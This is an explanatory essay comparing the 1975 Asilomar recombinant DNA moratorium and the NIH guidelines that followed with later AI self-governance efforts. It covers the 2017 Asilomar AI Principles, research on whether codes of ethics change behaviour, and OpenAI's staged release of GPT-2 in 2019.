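# Attempts to Apply Asilomar-Style Self-Governance to Artificial Intelligence

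## What happened at Asilomar in 1975, and why did biologists comply?

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California, to decide whether to resume certain experiments that leading biologists had asked everyone to stop. They agreed on safety rules for work with recombinant DNA. Sixteen months later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for a large share of American biomedical research, made a stricter version of those rules a condition of its funding. Asilomar has since become the standard example of self-governance in science, meaning rules that the people or organisations doing the work set for themselves without being legally required to.

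Since 2017, researchers and companies in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried something similar through shared principles, staged releases of models, a public call for a six-month pause, written safety commitments and, in 2026, a campaign to slow the development of the most capable systems. How much we can expect of such efforts depends partly on why the biologists complied. Goodwill among scientists explains the first months fairly well, but much less of what followed.

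To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from two different organisms with enzymes and joins the pieces into one molecule. A virus or a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that copies itself independently of the chromosome) then carries the molecule into a host cell, where it multiplies along with the host. The usual host, the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, caused concern because strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, or DNA from a tumour virus, might therefore escape from a laboratory culture into the human population, with no known way to remove it.

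### The letter of 1974 and the moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was the first to stop. His laboratory had joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters, and a graduate student, Janet Mertz, was preparing to put such a hybrid into *E. coli*. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was outraged at first, according to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast history based on interviews. But he consulted friends and colleagues, could not convince himself that there was no risk, and halted the experiment that December. He doubted that he had the right to take such a risk on behalf of the people who worked around him.

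Hardly anyone else could have done the experiment in 1971, because the original procedure needed six enzymes and probably no other laboratory had all six. Mertz cut the number to two. Then, at a conference in the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that he and Stanley Cohen had developed for combining DNA from any two organisms. The scientists in the audience voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and the Academy responded by forming a committee chaired by Berg. By then, as Time's *Doomsday* reported, other scientists were requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

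The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Its members asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. Type 1 involved constructing new plasmids that might carry antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacterial strains without those traits, or that combined resistances to clinically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature. Type 2 involved linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plans to insert ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

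Eleven people signed the letter, including Boyer and Cohen, whose method had made the problem urgent, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that compliance would mean postponing and perhaps abandoning some worthwhile experiments.

They had asked for a moratorium, an agreed temporary stop to a defined kind of work. They appointed no inspector and named no penalty, so the stop depended on a norm, a shared expectation that people uphold by approval and disapproval rather than by law. Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and "universally observed". Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an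 AI-safety research group, reaches the same conclusion. Nobody had the job of looking for violations, so "universally" can only mean that none came to light. Still, the moratorium went well beyond a statement of concern, because the pause lasted about seven months in a competitive field.

### What the conference decided

Most of the people at the Asilomar meeting were American, but attendees also included 52 scientists from 15 other countries, 16 reporters and four lawyers. They met to decide whether the pause should end and on what terms. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), concluded that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. Its two main principles were that scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment and that the strength of the containment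 should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because the estimates were admittedly guesses, the report recommended starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as knowledge improved.

The report sorted experiments by the source of the DNA and assigned them to four levels, each adding to the precautions of the one below.

| Estimated risk | Typical work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
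| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded animals in the safest available host | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure below that of the surroundings, hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
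| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The weakened hosts in the right-hand column were the newest idea. Biologists could breed strains of *E. coli*, and plasmids to go with them, that would die outside special laboratory conditions. The participants expected such strains to improve safety by many orders of magnitude and agreed to share them freely. Developing them also helped with compliance, because it gave people who wanted to get on with their experiments a technical problem to solve.

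Some work stayed off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture able to make a harmful product. Agreement was broad, but Grace records that Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, voted against the organisers' document, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The document was not binding, and Berg and colleagues urged individual scientists to use it as a guide until national authorities wrote their own codes.

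### How NIH turned advice into a funding condition

The NIH advisory committee that the 1974 signers had requested first met immediately after Asilomar, and NIH accepted its proposal to treat the conference's recommendations as interim rules. Writing permanent rules took more than a year. A July 1975 draft drew many critical letters, mostly from people who thought it too lax. In December the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. Donald Fredrickson, the new director of NIH, then insisted on a public hearing, which many of the scientists resented.

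NIH (1976) announced the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and applied them from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. They were stricter than the Asilomar rules. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes a scheme in which every permitted experiment with *E. coli* had a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. The biological level depended on how well researchers had shown that the host and its carrier could not survive outside the laboratory. The list of forbidden experiments grew to six classes and now included releasing any recombinant organism into the environment and transferring drug resistance to microbes not known to acquire it naturally, where this could undermine the drug's usefulness.

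Compliance was expensive. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) estimated that a safety cabinet cost about $5,000, with one needed for every three people doing P3 work, that ventilation meeting the P3 standard cost about $200 per square foot, and that a small P4 suite would cost around $750,000. Fewer than 30 facilities in the country could potentially have qualified as P4, so many groups faced a wait of unknown length under the rules.

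NIH also required several checks before it funded an experiment. The investigator assessed the hazard and proposed a containment level, and a biohazards committee at the university had to certify the arrangements. The scientists who reviewed the grant application then made their own assessment of the level required, and a new NIH office checked the paperwork before any money was released. Investigators had to ask permission before significantly changing an approved experiment. If they ignored these requirements, NIH would end the grant or contract.

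### Where the compliance came from

Two statements by officials suggest that goodwill alone would not have sustained compliance for long. The NIH impact statement described voluntary compliance with the Asilomar rules as high, but predicted that it would erode because scientists who disregarded them faced no sanction. Fredrickson went further in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalling that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Both statements come from an agency defending its decision to issue rules before finishing the environmental review that federal law required, so they are not neutral evidence. But they agree, and neither NIH nor Fredrickson had an obvious reason to belittle the scientists, whose conduct both praised.

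If that is right, the purely voluntary phase lasted less than two years and was weakening by the end. It lasted even that long partly because the field was tiny and the technique was new. It also helped that the technique's inventors were among the signers and other laboratories wrote to them for materials. A signer was well placed to learn who was planning what, and could decline to send a plasmid.

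The forbidden experiments were also few and easy to recognise. They were defined by ingredients and quantities (which virus, which toxin gene, how many litres), so a competent colleague could tell from a published description whether someone had done one. NIH planned to use this by asking journal editors to request an account of containment in every recombinant DNA paper. Biologists had little reason to run experiments they could not publish, and Fredrickson thought the practice could be "a powerful force for conformity".

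The pause also had an end date. The 1974 letter tied it to a meeting "early in the coming year", and the meeting took place on time. Scientists who held back were giving up months of work, with a fair prospect of resuming.

NIH funded most of the affected research in the United States, which gave biologists a reason to comply. American molecular biologists were used to having panels of their peers at NIH judge their proposals, and they preferred this to local review. Fredrickson noted that they did not want committees at their own universities second-guessing their experiments. NIH could therefore restrain them by adding a condition to their grants, without new powers or a new relationship with them. It is hard to say how much this mattered before 1976, because nobody had yet threatened a grant, but any biologist tempted to ignore the moratorium in 1974 would have known where their laboratory's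 money came from.

### The work NIH could not reach, and the city that stepped in

The original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained. Other federal agencies soon agreed to require them of the scientists they funded. The Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* stated that the guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research. NIH met with industry representatives in June 1976, and Fredrickson hoped that firms would adopt the rules voluntarily. Grace reports that researchers outside NIH's reach did follow them, which is encouraging, although companies then did only a small part of the work and had few products at stake.

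An interagency committee concluded in 1977 that only a federal statute could cover everyone. Members of that Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties. Scientists and their societies appealed against the bills, legislators became less enthusiastic during 1977 and 1978, and no statute followed. Fredrickson did not regret this; the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records his conviction that the country needed nothing beyond the NIH advisory committee.

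Local government moved faster. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard was planning a special facility for recombinant DNA work, and a critical article in a local weekly had stirred up residents. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. Two weeks later it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, according to *Current Opinion*, a report in Science for the People, a magazine for scientists critical of their own profession. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Biologists who had paused their work voluntarily in 1974 now had to pause for nearly as long by order of the city.

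The council also appointed a review board of seven residents. According to Cambridge Day, none had experience of biological research, and they included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would. In December 1976 they recommended unanimously that the research go ahead under rules adapted from NIH's. The council made the recommendation law in February 1977, and even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a complete ban, voted in favour, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported at the time.

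The residents did add some protections that the scientists had left out. Laboratory technicians, who were the most likely to catch a dangerous infection, got seats on the university committees, and the National Library of Medicine notes that workers also had to receive specific safety training. The Cambridge City Council applied its ordinance to "institutions proposing recombinant DNA research", whether or not they held federal grants, which closed a gap in the city that Congress left open nationally. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for a city biosafety committee, the direct successor of the one from the 1970s.

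### Criticism of the process

Historians have criticized Asilomar for letting a small group of scientists define the problem as laboratory safety and leave out weapons, ethics and the public. They also argue that the scientists did this partly to keep legislators away from their research.

No one disputes that the agenda was narrow. Grace notes that the conference explicitly excluded both military uses and the genetic engineering of humans, though people were already worried about these. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro, who had just isolated a single gene at Harvard, called a press conference to denounce their own achievement, partly out of concern about eugenics. NIH's 1976 impact statement gave weapons one paragraph, citing a government lawyer's opinion that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited making recombinant DNA for that purpose. It left the alteration of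 human heredity to a later, broader discussion. The conference also lacked some relevant scientific expertise. Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists should have brought in specialists on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic germ. With their advice, the conference might well have produced looser rules.

The evidence that scientists acted to avoid regulation is stronger for the later years than for the beginning. By 1977 scientists were openly lobbying against bills in Congress, and Fredrickson said one reason to issue guidelines quickly was to protect scientists' opportunity to continue their experiments while towns were threatening bans. In 1974, however, the signers were asking their own colleagues to give up work, and two of them had invented the method in question. They may have feared regulation, but that does not explain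 why Berg stopped in 1971, when the public had heard nothing about the matter.

Those involved have defended the process mainly by its results. Grace reports that Berg, looking back, counted the spread of physical safety precautions among Asilomar's most important consequences. This has some merit, because newcomers were entering the field from disciplines with no established habits for handling microbes. Fredrickson, who had to deal with the aftermath, called the beginnings honourable and argued that uncertainty about a risk justifies caution, whatever the risk turns out to be. Neither defence fully answers the complaint about who got to decide. The seven untrained residents on the Cambridge board paid attention to the technicians and took only four months to reach a conclusion close to NIH's own, which is awkward for the scientists.

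### A test for binding restraint

A rule can have wide support and still change nothing. Restraint is binding when it makes a party forgo something it would otherwise do, someone else checks compliance, and violations have serious consequences. The stages of events from 1974 to 1979 differed in what biologists gave up and for how long, who checked, and what the consequences were for breaking the rules.

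| Stage | What scientists gave up, and for how long | Who checked | Cost of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 1974 | Two types of experiment, for about seven months | Nobody formally; colleagues could notice | Disapproval |
| Asilomar rules, February 1975 | A short list of experiments, plus speed and convenience on the rest, for 16 months | Nobody formally | Disapproval |
| NIH guidelines, June 1976 | Six classes of experiment, and much P3 and P4 work until facilities existed; little change until January 1979 | University committees, grant reviewers and an NIH office | Loss of NIH funding |
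| Cambridge, July 1976 | All P3 and P4 work for six months, then any work outside the city's rules | From 1977, a city biohazards committee | At first disapproval; from 1977, a breach of city law |

The moratorium clearly passes the first part of the test, because people wanted to do these experiments, had the means, and by every account did not do them. It fails the second part. On the third, it relied only on reputation, which matters more among a few dozen laboratories that trade materials than it would among strangers. The Asilomar rules were even weaker in one respect, because they had no end date and so were harder to follow patiently. Fredrickson saw the agreements slipping under these rules.

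The restrictions became binding in June 1976, when NIH made following them a condition of its funding. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments that scientists by then judged harmless and lowered the containment levels for others. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on anyone. The NIH rules did not legally bind companies that paid for their own research, but state or local laws could, as the Cambridge ordinance did.

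## What did the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles ask, and of whom?

In January 2017, almost 42 years after the biologists met there, AI researchers gathered at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles for their own field. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014, organised the meeting. Thousands of people signed the principles, including several who now run companies that build the most capable AI systems. Almost nothing in the principles would have required signatories to give anything up.

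### The meeting and the vote

The conference lasted two and a half days and followed a workshop for researchers who held FLI grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names nearly 160 participants, about as many as attended the biologists' meeting in 1975. Many were professors, but participants also came from Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Apple, Baidu, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. The sponsors included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI. Sessions covered jobs, law and the prospect of machines at least as intelligent as people. FLI published talks only with the speaker's approval, whereas reporters had sat in on the biologists' discussions.

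In its accounts, FLI describes the conference as the sequel to one it held in Puerto Rico in 2015 and gives no reason for choosing Asilomar. But most participants must have noticed the parallel with the biologists' 1975 conference, and one participant, Katja Grace, had written the 2015 case study of it. Blue and Hogan argue in *Getting democracy wrong* (Journal of Digital Social Research, 2024) that the echo of 1975 helped FLI's agenda look legitimate. The parallel is also somewhat misleading, because the biologists had a moratorium to end and nobody in AI had paused their work in 2017.

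The organisers wanted to find out whether the field had a shared vision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they collected a long list of published views on how to manage AI, reduced it to a draft set of principles, surveyed the attendees and revised the draft. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added several and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for each version. At least 90% of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

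A threshold this high excludes many proposals. Anyone who wanted companies to stop some line of work would have had to persuade nine-tenths of a room that included those companies' senior staff. The proposals that failed presumably included ones that companies would have found burdensome, but the organisers' account does not list them. A related effect is easier to see in the text of the Principles. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) observes that when very different people have to agree on common values, they settle on abstract words such as "fair" or "dignity", which each of them can interpret differently.

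The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come in three groups. The five principles under "Research Issues" concern the goals, funding and culture of research. The 13 under "Ethics and Values" cover matters such as safety, privacy, human control and the sharing of benefits. The last five, under "Longer-term Issues", deal with AI that might equal or surpass human abilities.

Anyone can sign the principles through a form on FLI's website, and 5,720 people have, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. The principles reached people with the power to act on them. Three signatories have led frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time: Demis Hassabis, who already ran DeepMind; Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic; and Musk, who founded xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI also signed, and later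 co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke on a panel at the conference.

### Four principles that might have restrained someone

Most of the principles describe a desirable outcome without specifying who should bring it about. Only numbers 5 and 9 place a duty on the people who build AI, and number 9 only gives them a share of responsibility for the moral implications of their work. Judging by their titles, four principles seem as if they could have restricted what someone did.

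Principle 5, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A company would breach it by cutting its tests short to release a product before a rival, but it could still race if it did not skimp on safety. AI had no agreed safety standards in 2017, so a breach would have been hard to prove. Usually only employees would have known which tests their managers had dropped, and Mittelstadt points out that employees who put the public interest before the company's often suffer serious personal consequences. If one had spoken out anyway, the company would have received some bad publicity.

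Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference and signed the principles, raised a more basic problem in an interview with Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, when he asked how to get people to cooperate in the first place. He thought a shared culture had to come first and doubted that AI had one, because programmers, roboticists and data scientists have no common training or licence.

Principle 18 says that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". Governments run arms races, but the principles were written for researchers. A company might have breached the spirit of Principle 18 by taking on weapons work, and its staff could have noticed. Something similar happened at Google, which withdrew from Maven, a US military project, after employees protested, as Hagendorff (2019) recounts in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. Staff can evidently influence their employer,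 although Hagendorff suspects that Google's fear for its reputation played a part and does not connect the protest with Asilomar. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2017 that the arms race was already happening. In September 2026, according to FLI, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty.

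The title of principle 19, "Capability Caution", is misleading. Signatories agree to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", which restricts what they believe but not what they build. A laboratory could enlarge its models as fast as its budget allowed and still comply. The only way to breach the principle is to insist that AI will never be able to do something, which anyone could notice and which would lead at worst to an argument. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and agreed with the wording, but objected that it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was imminent, which Weld considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

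Principle 22 comes closest to a rule. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number, so running such a system without those measures would be a breach. But nobody defined "strict", and a company whose models write its code and help plan its experiments can say that it never "designed" a self-improving system. Outsiders had no right to inspect a company's systems, and even if an insider had revealed a breach, no one had the authority to make the company stop. No company had such a system in 2017, so agreeing didn't require any of them to change what they were doing. The principle began to matter in practice only when AI took on a growing share of the leading companies' research, as it did in 2026.

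None of the four was a binding restraint. People could have noticed some breaches, and employees might have punished their company for one, but the principles assigned nobody to check compliance and set no penalty. Most of them were also much vaguer than the biologists' list of forbidden experiments. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not claim to have written rules. In its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals".

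### Whether codes of ethics change what people do

Aspirations might still influence conduct if reading them changed people's decisions. Nobody seems to have tested this for the Asilomar principles, but *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested it for a longer and more detailed text, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the other half that it rested on the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

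Everyone then answered the same 11 vignettes, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online. For each, participants chose between two courses of action or said that they were unsure. In one, a developer with unfinished work could copy company data onto a personal drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office. Among both students and professionals, the answers of those who had seen the code did not differ significantly from the answers of those who had not on any of the vignettes.

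One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Recognising the news story seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written the software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who followed the news may already have been more scrupulous.

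I would not read the main result as proof that codes do nothing, and neither should a reader who wants codes to fail.

The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the text of the code added. The groups were small, with about 50 professionals in each, so by a rough calculation the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of 25 percentage points or more. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits and note that earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, though several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

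Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of professional behaviour that may explain the mixture. It found that codes had a discernible effect on unethical conduct only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. Mittelstadt argues that medicine can do this because doctors have a duty to put the patient first, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and licensing boards and courts to punish negligence. AI developers have no equivalent of any of these. The ACM can expel a member, but that person can still write software. Signing an unenforceable code therefore has no downside for a developer and can improve the developer's reputation.

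Hagendorff compared 21 sets of AI guidelines, including the Asilomar principles, and likewise concluded that they mostly have no effect on decisions. The main reason is commercial pressure, since companies want to move fast and skipping ethical questions is the easiest course. Hagendorff adds that guidelines can do harm by suggesting to legislators that the industry can govern itself. Both authors rely partly on the ACM experiment, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their evidence were separate. Their argument about incentives is stronger, and it fits what happened in biology, where compliance was slipping until NIH made funding depend on following the rules.

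### The complaint about who set the agenda

Blue and Hogan object more to the people behind the principles than to the principles' weakness. They accuse FLI of using the process to promote longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today), shutting out the public, and strengthening the industry's control over how society governs AI.

The first charge is partly right. FLI gave most of a day to human-level AI and superintelligence, and the last five principles put those subjects on the agenda of a field that many thought had more urgent problems. But the other 18 principles largely cover matters such as privacy, courts and the sharing of wealth. Blue and Hogan also describe the sessions as concerned with ways to circumvent regulation, but the published programme includes a morning on updating laws and treaties to keep pace with AI.

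They have a better case on public involvement, despite some errors. They say that over 1,000 people attended, more than six times the number Conn lists, and that Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, was absent, although she is on Conn's list. The other critics they name, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, are not on it. More importantly, FLI chose the guests, and outsiders could only endorse the finished text. The process had nothing like the Cambridge review board of residents.

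To support the charge about industry, Blue and Hogan quote a 2008 article in which Paul Berg himself warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for scientists to settle its regulation with the public. They also recall a workshop in 2000 where veterans of the 1975 meeting and others concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial interests. AI in 2017 was at least as commercial as biotechnology, and three of the seven members of the conference's scientific committee had posts at Microsoft, Google or IBM. No one has proven that the principles helped these companies avoid regulation, and FLI has not used them for that purpose. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in February 2026 that safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to act.

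### How far the influence can be traced

Defenders can accept most of this and still argue that the principles worked indirectly. On this view, the conference made it respectable for AI researchers to worry about safety, because well-known scientists heard one another take the subject seriously and then signed the principles. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, some of whose researchers helped develop the principles, reported more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January 2017. Its director called the conference "an important moment in the development of AI" (CSER, 2017).

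This is plausible but hard to separate from what was happening anyway. FLI had been funding safety research since before the conference, and its two open letters of 2015 had attracted tens of thousands of supporters. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind presented safety work at the workshop that preceded the meeting, so both companies already employed people to do it. A signature also doesn't show that somebody changed their mind, as Weld's case illustrates. Surveys of researchers' attitudes before and after the conference might have answered the question.

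FLI makes a larger claim on another page, headed *Asilomar AI Principles*, where it describes them as "broadly recognized as formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". Later documents certainly resemble them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), found agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, all of which have some counterpart in the Asilomar text. But this resemblance is weak evidence that the principles influenced them, because later authors could have drawn directly on the same sources. Lin described the principles as "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the White House and the engineering society IEEE.

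The more distinctive principles are a better test because fewer earlier documents contained them. They had little visible influence on the guidelines of the next two years. Racing and self-improving systems are not among the five themes that Jobin and colleagues identified. Hagendorff wrote that none of the 21 guidelines discussed existential threats, overlooking Asilomar's principle 21, which names "catastrophic or existential risks". Since a scholar comparing the documents line by line missed it, the longer-term principles had probably made little impression on the wider ethics debate by 2019.

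Direct borrowing is easier to establish. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution without the force of law, reproduces the principles and credits the conference. FLI quoted one of the principles in its 2023 letter calling for a pause. Principles may also help people who check products. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's own employees audit each system against the company's declared principles before release, which would at least give someone the job of looking for violations.

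## What did OpenAI gain by releasing GPT-2 in stages?

In February 2019, two years after the meeting that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. Neither the law nor the principles required this. Over the next nine months, the company published the model in four sizes, smallest first, and worked with outside researchers to look for misuse. The practice, known as staged release, continued after GPT-2. In 2026, AI companies were still limiting who could use their newest models, although by then the US government sometimes set the limits.

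### What OpenAI withheld, and why

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numerical values that training adjusts. Given an opening line, it could sometimes continue coherently for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on heavily covered subjects such as Brexit, did poorly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

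OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages in bulk. People could already do this by hand, but a good language model would make it much cheaper. The company therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2 from the paper, so it hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time to talk.

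In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions of GPT-2 and share the largest ones privately with research partners. It listed the factors it was weighing, such as how soon others would copy the model and how much demand there was for good uses, but it did not name any result that would stop the next release.

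| Version | When OpenAI published it | Delay after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February 2019 | None |
| 355 million | May 2019 | About 3 months |
| 774 million | August 2019 | About 6 months |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | Nearly 9 months, but students published a copy after about 6 |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

### What researchers did with the time

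Four universities and institutes studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how credible readers found the text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, which made the model's output seem more credible than it typically was, but a propagandist would also choose which samples to use.

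A later Cornell survey rated the credibility of each version's output on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to publish the full model, because it would add little to what was already public. That reasoning is sensible, but a company that compares each version only with the previous one can approve many small increases that add up to a large one. The increase from the 355-million to the 774-million version had been more than three times as large as the last.

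Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, training the finished models further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. They found that the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had. The finding matters for release decisions because fine-tuning a model without the developer's help requires its weights.

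GPT-2's output proved hard to detect. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. If such a detector also misjudged 5% of human writing, it would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts; with a 0.1% error rate, it would flag 1,000. OpenAI concluded that detection software had to be combined with human judgment and information about where a text came from. The University of Texas was studying how well detectors worked on fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, and the University of Oregon was developing tests for bias.

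Finally, OpenAI looked for actual misuse. By November it had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or cases of misuse. The company conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. It may have found no misuse because the delay worked, because the misuse was well hidden, or because the model was not much use to spammers. The last explanation has some support, since from August anyone could download a version that readers found nearly as credible as the full one, and OpenAI still found no misuse by November.

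None of these results delayed a release, as far as OpenAI's reports show. In its August announcement of the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that the evidence on credibility made it more cautious about publishing language models. By November other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

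### How quickly others rebuilt the model

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a copy of the full version. Some had deliberately followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, decided against releasing the large model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar system they had built. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published its text generator only at 345 million parameters, noting that this matched what others had released. Other groups may have kept their models private for commercial reasons, so OpenAI's example may not explain all of this restraint.

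Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, nearly broke the pattern. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had spent about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600–800 of his own money on a full-size copy. Google provided the expensive part, the computing power, for free through a programme for researchers that didn't require formal qualifications. Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

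Several people tried to persuade Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2. Staff at OpenAI talked with him for an hour, and he came away grateful but still inclined to publish. He withheld the model after a safety researcher made a different argument: someone would one day build something truly dangerous, and the habit of respecting other people's safety concerns had to exist by then. By that time he also knew that his model was much weaker than he had thought. Leahy's *Addendum* gives the two models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 8.63, roughly as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words, and Leahy's copy scored 109.47. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had published. He therefore gave up little of practical value by following the norm, though he did give up a release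 he had promised in public, and nothing else prevented him from publishing.

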